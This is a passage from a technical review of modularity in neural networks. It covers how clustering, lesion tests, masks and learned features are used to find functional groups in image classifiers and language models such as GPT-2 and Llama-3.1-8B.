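| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
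| | Correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| | Correlations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| | Correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues also clustered each network layer by layer, so there are 20 lesion results. The Fisher statistic is significant in 19 of them. The effect measure is below 1 for 13 results, and it is more than two standard errors above 1 for only five, four of which are for VGG-16. So almost every partition contained some unusually important subclusters, but the typical subcluster was usually no more important than random neurons.

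The CIFAR-10 network shows the gap most clearly. If all its subclusters were alike, an effect measure of 0.682 would mean that removing one did about half the damage of removing a random group. For VGG-16, 1.205 would mean about one and a half times the damage. Hod and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with L2 regularisation, so some of its clusters may be nearly disconnected groups, whose removal would change almost nothing. That might explain the low figure, though they did not test it. With 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, the network's effect measure was higher (0.910 and 0.737) but still below 1.

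The random groups match a subcluster's size and layer but not the strength of its neurons' connections. Clustering could group neurons with large weights, and removing them might do more damage than removing average neurons even if their jobs were unrelated. A control that also matched the neurons' total edge weight would distinguish this effect from that of a shared job.

### Results for coherence

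The visualisation score was significant in 15 of 20 results. Of the other five, four came from the small convolutional network and one from the CIFAR-10 network clustered layer by layer on its weights. The differences between subclusters and random groups were usually small. For the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, subclusters typically scored about 10% to 20% higher.

The correlation graph of the CIFAR-10 network gave much larger differences, with scores about twice those of random groups. But that graph joins neurons that respond to the same images, and the score measures whether one image can excite them together, so some success was to be expected. The weight graph contains no information about responses, so its smaller differences are better evidence that wiring and function are related.

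Only 6 of the 40 class tests were significant, one of them exactly at the cutoff. By the effect measure, lesions of subclusters had a narrower range across classes than lesions of random groups in all 20 cases. In VGG-16, removing a subcluster did more damage overall than removing random neurons, but the damage was more even across classes. If the clusters have jobs, those jobs are more likely to be something like processing a texture than recognising a particular animal.

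Overall, Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by correlations, which surprised them because the weight graph requires no data. A later paper by some of the same group, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The lesion results support only the weaker claim that most of the networks contain some specialised groups.

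Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons to add two digits shown side by side, a task that Filan and colleagues also used. They clustered the neurons and, for each cluster in the first hidden layer, mapped the pixels that its neurons' responses correlate with. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons did so much less. An engineer would hope to see this separation, but it is easiest to achieve in the first hidden layer, because the two digits arrive on different pixels and neurons that specialise in one digit also have their heaviest weights on that side. The maps don't cover later layers, which have to combine the digits.

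### Groups of near-copies

A group of neurons that all do the same thing would pass both tests, because one image would excite them all, and lesioning the whole group would remove every copy while removing random neurons would leave some. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a less interesting kind of specialisation than a group that divides a sub-task among different neurons.

They doubt that redundancy is the whole explanation, partly because correlation graphs should be better than weight graphs at finding copies, yet the correlation clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. But in the CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with dropout, the correlation clusters were far more coherent than the weight clusters.

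Their other reason is that VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should contain fewer copies, also had important and coherent clusters. But the paper reports the same numbers for these networks' lesion tests as for their visualisation tests, down to the standard errors. At least one set must be a mistake, so this evidence needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Independent evidence suggests that dropout does produce copies. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording trained 270 small perceptrons on MNIST with different kinds and amounts of regularisation and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Dropout raised *Q* more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, although they had expected it to make neurons harder to group, and the number of clusters barely changed. They attribute this to the neurons within each cluster becoming near-copies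 of each other, perhaps so that when dropout switches one off, another can supply the same information.

Lange and colleagues suggest that duplicated neurons may also explain why dropout made weight graphs easier to divide in the experiments of Filan and colleagues. That is plausible, since copies would tend to have heavy weights to the same neurons, but Lange and colleagues measured similarity in what neurons do and did not cluster the weights. If they are right, some of the clearest clustering in ordinary perceptrons reflects duplication rather than groups of neurons doing separate jobs.

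### Starting from a sub-task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) work in the opposite direction. They choose a sub-task, then search the trained network for the weights that perform it.

They first train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights. Then they learn a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of staying in the network. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the masked network does well on the sub-task. A penalty also pushes the probabilities down, so weights that the sub-task doesn't need drop out. The mask can't rescale a weight, because that could change what the network computes.

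Csordás and colleagues work with weights because they think clusters of neurons can hide functions. They compare a neuron to a wire that carries information, and say the weights do the computing. Two functions can use the same neurons through different weights, which a partition of the neurons can't show.

They looked for two properties of a modular network. It should use different weights for different functions, and it should reuse the same weights when it needs a function twice. To test for separation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks separated the two operations to some degree. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

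To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own inputs and outputs. They gave the perceptron one sum at a time so that it could use a single adder for both. The table shows how often the perceptron answered correctly when they kept or removed the weights in the mask for *a* + *b*.

| Weights in use | Correct on *a* + *b* | Correct on *c* + *d* |
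|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would give 1%. The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps) separated even more cleanly, with 2% and 100% in the last row.

The last row is also a check on the method. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask could assemble a circuit that the full network doesn't use. If the mask had done that, removing those weights should not have destroyed the network's ability to compute *a* + *b*.

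Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether a network shares weights between operations depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest this is probably because a standard network cannot easily send data from different places to one shared module without also transforming the data on the way. Clusters found by partitioning may therefore correspond to places in the input, as in the two-digit images, and two clusters may do the same job.

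The same thing happened when a network learned a series of tasks, each showing MNIST digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Only the first layer has to change between tasks. Csordás and colleagues gave the network a fresh first layer for each task, but it used mostly new weights in the later layers until it ran out of unused ones.

They also found weights that serve a single class. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they learned one mask for all ten classes and another for the data with one class left out, then removed the weights that appeared only in the first mask. Accuracy fell sharply on the left-out class but barely changed on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

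This doesn't contradict Hod and colleagues, whose clusters were rarely specific to a class. The weights that serve one class may be spread across many neurons that also serve other classes. In that case, the network would have functional parts that no partition of its neurons could isolate.

Masks are also limited, because the researcher has to name the sub-task in advance, and a network may divide its work in ways nobody would guess. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They learned a mask from a subset of commands that contained all the rules but not all the combinations. The masked network did badly on the missing combinations, which suggests that the full network had used separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

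### Inputs and outputs give different groups

Other methods group neurons that resemble each other, whether or not they are connected. Watanabe and colleagues compare the neurons' connections. According to Csordás and colleagues, a later method by Watanabe (2019) builds a hierarchy of clusters from the neurons' activations. Csordás and colleagues object that neither kind of group necessarily corresponds to a function.

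The method based on connections combines a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one measure of similarity. Lange and colleagues asked whether neurons that are similar "upstream", in how the input drives them, are also similar "downstream", in how they affect the output. Two neurons may respond to the same stroke in a digit while one raises the score for "3" and the other raises the score for "8", so they are similar only upstream. Two neurons that respond to different strokes but both raise the score for "7" are similar only downstream.

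Lange and colleagues used four basic measures of similarity between two neurons in the same layer:

- Upstream: how strongly their responses vary together across images, and how similarly they react to small changes in the pixels.
- Downstream: how similarly small changes in the two neurons affect the network's output, and how much the effect of one neuron on the error depends on the other.

They also used a rescaled version of each, making eight measures in total. For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*. A layer of 64 neurons rarely had more than six clusters.

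Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give similar groups. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little about which neurons belong together. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks had learned. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. Lange and colleagues caution that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, so networks trained on tasks with clear parts might behave differently.

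The distinction also applies to the tests of Hod and colleagues. The visualisation score is an upstream measure because it depends on what excites a group, while a lesion shows how removing the group affects the output. A cluster that passes one of these tests may fail the other. Whether a partition recovers a network's functions therefore depends on which sense of function is meant.

### How separate the parts have to be

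The two-digit networks of Béna and Goodman specialised only when the two halves were almost disconnected. The published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), confirms this pattern using halves of 25 neurons instead of 100 and a lesion test instead of the measure based on weights. The test removes one half and records the loss of accuracy.

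All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when *Q* was above 0.4. At *Q* = 0.4, about 69 connections still run in each direction between the halves, although in principle each half needs only one bit from the other. Networks can exchange more than this minimum unless something prevents it.

Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions and found several that encourage specialisation:

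- The inputs have to be separable. If the two digits are usually the same, each half can learn about both from its own input, and the halves don't specialise. Specialisation was stronger when one half received digits and the other letters.
- Resources have to be scarce. If both halves see both digits, they specialise mainly when each is too small to recognise two digits on its own. If each sees only its own digit, the number of connections between them matters most.
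- The architecture matters. Separate inputs and a narrow layer before the output both increased specialisation.

They also found that specialisation changes while a network processes its input, as information passes between the halves. A single label for each half would miss these changes.

Other studies suggest that function doesn't simply follow from structure. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* analyses simplified linear networks mathematically and concludes that even modules built into an architecture are not guaranteed to specialise. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti trained recurrent networks with a penalty that pushes two chosen groups of neurons towards independent activity. The groups' responses separated earlier in training than their weights did. So for part of training, a network can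 have functional groups that are hard to see in the weight graph.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues report that spectral clustering divides ordinary trained models into highly entangled clusters. Models they trained to have more separate clusters did not specialise more by task, but their circuits (the sets of components needed for a particular behaviour) were smaller. Separation may therefore make a network easier to study even if each cluster doesn't have its own job.

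Evidence from large vision networks is more encouraging. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that when a network's layers split into parallel branches, neurons with related functions tend to gather in the same branch. They also report evidence that similar groups exist in networks without branches. Separate branches are an extreme form of structural modularity, so the main finding agrees with Béna and Goodman's. The evidence from networks without branches is more relevant to partitioning, which has to find groups that no designer separated.

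### What a passed test says about one cluster

A subcluster with no special role has a 5% chance of doing more damage when removed than all 19 of its random groups. A perceptron with 16 clusters and four hidden layers can have up to 64 subclusters, so about three could pass this test by luck. The Fisher statistic can show that too many subclusters passed for luck to explain all of them, but not which ones have a special role.

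A claim about one of the 64 subclusters would need many more random groups. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 64. Meeting that threshold takes at least 1,279 random groups, and with that number, removing the subcluster must lower accuracy more than removing any of them. The researcher could then say that removing these 30 neurons lowers accuracy on this set of test images more than removing 30 random neurons from the same layer usually does.

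Lesioning a subcluster shows how much removing its neurons damages the network, but doesn't identify their job. The neurons may do several unrelated things or just have large weights, and moving some of them to another cluster might give a better boundary. A lesion also doesn't show that a computation happens in the neurons removed, because they may only pass on information that other neurons computed. A high visualisation score shows that a single image excites these neurons unusually strongly, but not that they respond to the same thing in ordinary photographs.

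Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen for clusters that deserve closer study. To claim that a cluster detects wheels, for example, a researcher would have to show that its neurons respond to wheels in real images, that removing them harms the network's ability to recognize wheels much more than its other abilities, and that other neurons can't detect wheels in their place.

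## Partitioning transformers and language models

In a perceptron, the weights show directly which neurons feed which. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has more complicated connections, so researchers must choose the nodes and edges of its graph before they can look for clusters.

A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a block of 3,072 neurons, which works on each position separately.

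### The residual stream

For each token, GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Every head and neuron takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) writes the stream at any layer as an exact sum of the token and position embeddings and the outputs of all earlier heads and neurons.

Each neuron's weights join it to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so no weight joins a neuron in layer 2 to a neuron in layer 9, although the first can strongly affect the second. If the coordinates were graph nodes, each would have edges to nearly all of the model's 36,864 neurons, much as a clock net reaches flip-flops all over a chip.

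The coordinates are also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, and an early neuron added its output along the direction (1, 0), and a later neuron took its input from the same direction. The two neurons would share one coordinate. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees and adjust all the weights to match, that direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the neurons share two coordinates. Apart from the normalisation steps between layers, the model still computes the same thing.

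Joining neurons directly avoids this problem. We multiply the earlier neuron's outgoing weights by the later neuron's incoming weights, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. The result is 1 both before and after the rotation. But every neuron can then have an edge to every neuron in every other layer, which makes 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small. Wang also counts heads and the input and output matrices, and gets about 630 million possible connections for GPT-2 small and 130 billion for Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights.

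### Attention and superposition

Attention heads add a second difficulty. A head compares a "query" from each position with "keys" from earlier positions to calculate how much to draw on each of them. These attention weights change with every text, but the matrices that produce the queries, the keys and the content that the head moves (the "values") stay fixed. An earlier head can affect a later one through any of the three, so a pair of heads has three possible edge weights. A graph of the fixed matrices shows only which connections are possible, and a given text may use few of them.

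Superposition is a third difficulty. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere slightly with each other. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features, and a single feature may involve many neurons.

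For example, suppose feature A raises two neurons by 1, while feature B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The features are separate, because the sum of the two neurons responds only to A and the difference only to B. But both features use both neurons, so no division of the neurons can separate them.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) define three levels of modularity to deal with such cases. At the unit level, different computations use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, a rotation separates the computations into different subspaces, as in the example. At the linear level, a more general linear map, within limits, separates them. They learned decompositions at each level for vision models, language models and recurrent networks, and tested them by ablating one part at a time. Networks without unit-level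 modularity often had clear modularity in subspaces. In language models, syntax and semantics used separate subspaces, although the sets of neurons involved overlapped.

So a failure to find clusters of neurons doesn't show that a transformer has no modules. But looser definitions of a module are easier to satisfy. Dividing 1,000 neurons into two groups takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, while a rotation of 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 adjustable angles. Saha and colleagues also tested distinctions that people already make, such as syntax and semantics, whereas graph partitioning has to find modules without such hints.

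### Graphs of attention heads

Wang's map is the closest thing a transformer has to a weight graph. It gives each possible connection a coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

*W* is the matrix through which the earlier component adds to the stream, *R* is the matrix through which the later one takes its input, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute cosine of the angle between the earlier neuron's output direction and the later neuron's input direction. If the directions were random, *C*² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small, so a typical *C* would be about 0.04.

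Because the formula divides by the sizes of both matrices, multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves *C* unchanged, and the arbitrary scales that distort a perceptron's weight graph do not affect it. However, *C* does not measure strength, so a head that hardly changes the stream can have the same coefficients as one that dominates it.

In the models Wang mapped, 70–89% of head pairs were far from the chance level, some more aligned than random directions would be and others less. Wang then ran the Louvain method on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found five communities, with a *Q* of 0.283. One contains all five induction heads, which copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came after it. Ablating this community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%.

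Researchers already knew these five induction heads, so grouping them without any information about copying is a real success. But removing any group that contains all five should damage copying, so the ablation doesn't show that the community's other heads belong with them. *Q* also needs its own baseline, because the chance level of 1/768 applies only to single pairs.

Wang's other main finding is that deleting a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion weights. This subspace is not a set of heads or neurons, so partitioning the heads or neurons could not find it.

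*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates modularity on graphs of interactions between heads, but only as auxiliary evidence.

### Neurons grouped by weights or activity

Most attempts to group parts of transformers group neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that individual neurons mainly specialise in one function, and explored ways of grouping them into modules by function. The grouping settled early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did.

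In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and Mistral 7B, a language model. They clustered the neurons in each layer by their incoming weights, using a version of k-means that makes all clusters the same size, with 96 clusters per layer in ViT and 128 in Mistral. The idea is that neurons with similar incoming weights are often active together. Like Watanabe and colleagues' method, their method groups similar neurons rather than densely connected ones.

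Separately, they scored neurons by how active they were on one kind of input compared with a broad baseline, and removed the top-scoring ones until accuracy on that input fell by a set amount, which was 20% in Mistral. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, cut accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to 65% of its usual level, while accuracy on professional law stayed at 98%. More strangely, removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while removing the neurons for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%.

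Pochinkov and colleagues then checked whether the neurons for one kind of input were concentrated in a few clusters. Their score ran from 0.5 for neurons spread evenly over the clusters to 1 for neurons all in one cluster. The trained models scored higher than randomly initialised ones. The concentration was strongest in the early layers of ViT, and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

A randomly initialised model is a weaker baseline than the shuffle test, which keeps the trained weights. They also had only one random model of each kind, and the neurons they selected for different inputs overlapped in much the same pattern in the random model as in the trained one. Their interventions removed the neurons selected for an input, not whole clusters, so the results don't show that any cluster has a particular function.

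Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons by their activity on sample texts in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They divided the neurons and the texts at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with the texts on which it was most active. Their score multiplies the average activity inside these pairs by a term that rewards balanced group sizes.

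With the middle-sized model's neurons split into five groups, their algorithm scored 56.9 and the best of five standard clustering methods scored 34.6. This is a weak test because only their algorithm is designed to maximise the score. The comparison also can't show whether the neurons divide more cleanly than they would if their activity were shuffled.

### Neurons that affect the same predictions

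Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give the strongest evidence so far that partitioning can find working parts in an ordinary language model. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Their edges come from the neurons' effects on predictions and not from the weights:

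1. For each of about ten million prompts, estimate how much each neuron affects the most likely next token. The estimate multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's log probability changes with that activation. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Join two neurons if they appear together in these lists far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
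3. Partition the graph with the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model at six values of γ, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on ten million other prompts by switching neurons off.

To check the first step, they compared its scores with earlier work that had identified 28 neurons in one layer as the model's addition mechanism. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28.

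A community passes the test on a prompt if, in some set of its layers, switching off the community changes the prediction a lot, switching off all the neurons also changes it a lot, and switching off all the neurons except the community's changes it little. In the last two cases, the researchers leave on a few neurons that matter for more than 20% of prompts. They measure change by the KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. A large change is at least 0.7, and a small one is at most 0.2.

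One community has six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", switching them off gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping these six and four of the always-needed neurons, and switching off the other 86,006 neurons in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053. The table shows this and four other communities.

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Prediction | Prediction without the community |
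|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential | crucial |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Copying a name | 7 | 4 | A warning about malware disguised as Delta.exe | Delta | location |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Addition | 8 | 2 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |

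On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. On 8.7%, a single community passed in four or more layers together, and on 3.3%, in twelve or more. These explanations are partial because the attention heads and all other layers keep running during the tests.

Some communities could pass by luck, since each prompt gets many tests. Shilov and colleagues therefore shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which kept every community's size and layers the same. In an experiment with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Filan and colleagues had used shuffling to test whether a network's wiring is unusually easy to divide. Shilov and colleagues' test of whether the groups are unusually good at their supposed jobs is closer to what a reverse engineer wants to know.

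The same experiment suggests that neurons that are active together aren't necessarily important together, which is a problem for methods that group neurons by activity. When Shilov and colleagues picked the top neurons by activation alone, the resulting communities covered only 2.5–2.7% of the prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. The shuffled communities did have an advantage, since they consisted of neurons that the better method had already picked.

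The best single value of γ covered 5.7% of the prompts, and all six together covered 10.3%. Eight further values added less than 0.1 percentage points. One explanation is that modules differ in size, so each γ finds only some of them. Another is that modules overlap, in which case a partition can separate neurons that work together, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge.

Neurons in the same community sometimes do the same task. In the "an" community, removing any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it resembles the near-copies that may account for some clusters in image classifiers. In the community that copies names, by contrast, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

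Most of the communities do simple things. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to label 5,281 of them, and it classed 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as mainly lowering the probability of particular words. Only 4% were for retrieval and computation, such as arithmetic or copying. Some labels may be wrong, and the method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

Nearly 90% of the prompts remain unexplained. The functions behind them may be spread over many neurons, as superposition would predict, or the method may have missed them. The method analyzes only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find groups that work across several positions. Small groups of neurons may therefore do more in this model than the measured coverage shows.

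### Whole weight matrices and neurons chosen by task

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used much larger nodes. They studied Llama-2 7B and two variants of it, and each node is an entire weight matrix, seven per layer. (They call these matrices modules.)

To build the edges, they first had ChatGPT 3.5 list the cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, needed to answer questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix survived. The edge between two matrices is heavy if both largely survive pruning for datasets that require the same skills. The graph thus depends on ChatGPT's skill lists as well as on Llama-2.

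Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain method to find communities in a graph of matrices and in a corresponding graph of skills. They then compared the skill communities with the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory and language. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical divisions, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and pruning level.

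They also tested the communities of matrices by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Fine-tuning only the matrices in the community linked to a skill changed the weights most, but it did not clearly improve accuracy more than fine-tuning a random set of the same size. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. The test was fair and the communities failed it, but a matrix with millions of weights can take part in many functions, so the result is only weak evidence about smaller modules.

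Researchers can find much more distinct groups by starting from a task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the 0.1% of neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks in six language models. Removing the neurons for language tasks lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could still largely reason.

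These are functional groups at the level of single neurons, which superposition could have ruled out. But no partitioning algorithm found them, and neurons with a common role need not be closely connected. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compared the modularity of neurons involved in processing rare tokens with that of 100 random groups of the same size, and reported no clustering.

### Learned features

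Because of superposition, many researchers use learned features instead of neurons as the graph's nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has one meaning, such as "text about football". The features describe the model only approximately because the autoencoder makes errors.

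*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) clusters such features into "lobes", named after the lobes of the brain, according to how often they fire together. One of its measures is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 passages. By chance, they would fire together in about 10. If they fire together in 90, the coefficient is 0.89.

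The study then tests whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in the model's activation space. One test trains a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and another compares the lobes with a clustering by direction, using randomly permuted labels as the baseline. The phi coefficient gave the best match, and the results suggest that features that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. The evidence about what a lobe does comes from the types of document that activate it most. Given the results for co-active neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, that evidence is not enough to call a lobe a module.

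An attribution graph resembles a circuit diagram. For a single prompt, it shows how strongly each feature influences later features and the predicted token. Researchers simplify these graphs by merging features with similar roles into "supernodes". They originally did this by hand, but three later studies automate it in different ways.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) forms supernodes using decision rules, with thresholds that its developers refined on trial circuits. They tested the supernodes in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, by swapping them and comparing the effect with that of swapping matched random groups. Every prompt required two facts in sequence, such as the state a city is in and then that state's capital. The study did not compare its groups with those of a clustering algorithm because the field had no standard one. The paper notes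 that attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, although it could change during the swaps. This may explain some of the failed swaps.

*ADAG* (2026) uses spectral clustering. For each pair of features, it measures how similar their attributions (what drives them) and their contributions (what they do to the output) are. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Two features with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This is sensible because Lange and colleagues found that neurons with similar inputs often have different effects.

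*ADAG* evaluates its clusters with the silhouette score, which compares a feature's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster. The score depends on the same attribution profiles used for clustering, so a high score is not independent evidence that the features in a cluster share a function.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. The model groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then revises the result. It is instructed to leave weak or irrelevant features ungrouped, whereas a partition must put every feature in a group. It is also instructed to separate features that represent a concept from features that make the analyzed model output the word for it. The groups therefore reflect what the features appear to mean more than how they are connected.

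An attribution graph also describes only one prompt, while a module should do the same job on many. Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features and automatically discovered thousands of these circuits, along with the behaviours they support. Shilov and colleagues therefore name this work as a close precedent for their search.

### Better coordinates and parameter components

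Another way to deal with superposition is to look for better coordinates before drawing the graph, such as the sum and the difference in the two-neuron example. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method that transforms each layer's activations so that the new coordinates interact as little as possible with those of the next layer. The method also drops directions that don't affect the output. The edges of the "interaction graph" show how strongly the coordinates of neighbouring layers affect each other.

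The method worked on two toy models, one that does modular addition and one that classifies CIFAR-10 images. It did not work well on two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT-2 small. The interactions were sometimes sparser than with coordinates from principal component analysis, but they were still relatively dense, and the new coordinates were no easier to interpret. A dense graph is hard to partition without cutting many or strong connections.

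*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides the weights themselves. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's parameters as a sum of components, each with a value for every weight. Training aims to make the components sum to the original weights, to make only a few of them necessary for each input, and to make each one simpler than the whole network.

Components can overlap. For example, a weight of 0.5 can be split into 0.3 in one component and 0.2 in another, whereas a partition of the weights would put the whole 0.5 in one group. The decomposition can therefore represent two mechanisms that use the same neurons, or even the same weights.

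*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related method, VPD, to language models. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each respond to one input direction and produce one output direction. Because a mechanism may involve pieces from several matrices, the last step partitions the pieces into groups.

The score for this partition is a description length, the number of bits needed to list the groups that matter for each input. With 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two pieces always matter for the same inputs, listing them separately takes 20 bits each time, while listing them as one group takes 10. If the second piece matters for only one in a hundred of these inputs, merging the two adds an irrelevant piece to the other 99 descriptions. The best partition balances the bits saved by merging against the irrelevant pieces it adds.

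This score does not require a fixed number of groups or densely wired modules. But as with n-cut, some partition always has the lowest score, even if the pieces are unrelated. A short description is evidence of modules only if it is much shorter than the best description of a shuffled record, in which each piece matters for the same number of inputs as before, but those inputs are chosen at random.

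## Training networks so that they divide into modules

Ordinary training produces clusters that are at best moderately better separated than chance. Researchers can increase the separation by penalising connections between clusters, starting from weights that already form clusters, or forcing most weights to zero. It is less clear whether the resulting clusters perform separate functions.

### Penalising eigenvalues

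Filan and colleagues penalised eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, because searching for the best n-cut after every training step would be slow and awkward. By the Cheeger inequality, small eigenvalues mean that a fairly good division exists.

An eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. If a symmetric matrix *S* has distinct eigenvalues, and *u* is the unit-length eigenvector that belongs to the eigenvalue λ, then

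$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial S} = u\,u^{\top}$$

The normalised Laplacian isn't symmetric, but *D*^(−1/2)(*D* − *A*)*D*^(−1/2) is, and it has the same eigenvalues. Working through to the weight of a single edge gives

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (f_i-f_j)^2 - \lambda\,(f_i^2+f_j^2), \qquad f_i = \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

In the graph of two triangles, the gradient of the second eigenvalue is 0.124 for the edge that joins the triangles, −0.041 for edges 1–2 and 5–6, and −0.011 for the other four. A training step that lowers the eigenvalue therefore weakens the joining edge and strengthens the edges inside the triangles. In a neural network, the edge weight is the absolute value of the network weight, so the last step in computing the gradient is to multiply by the sign of the network weight.

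Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels as input. They kept the networks small because computing eigenvalues took a lot of computation, although they found just before publication that a coding problem had caused most of it. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and trained ten networks in each setting.

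| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
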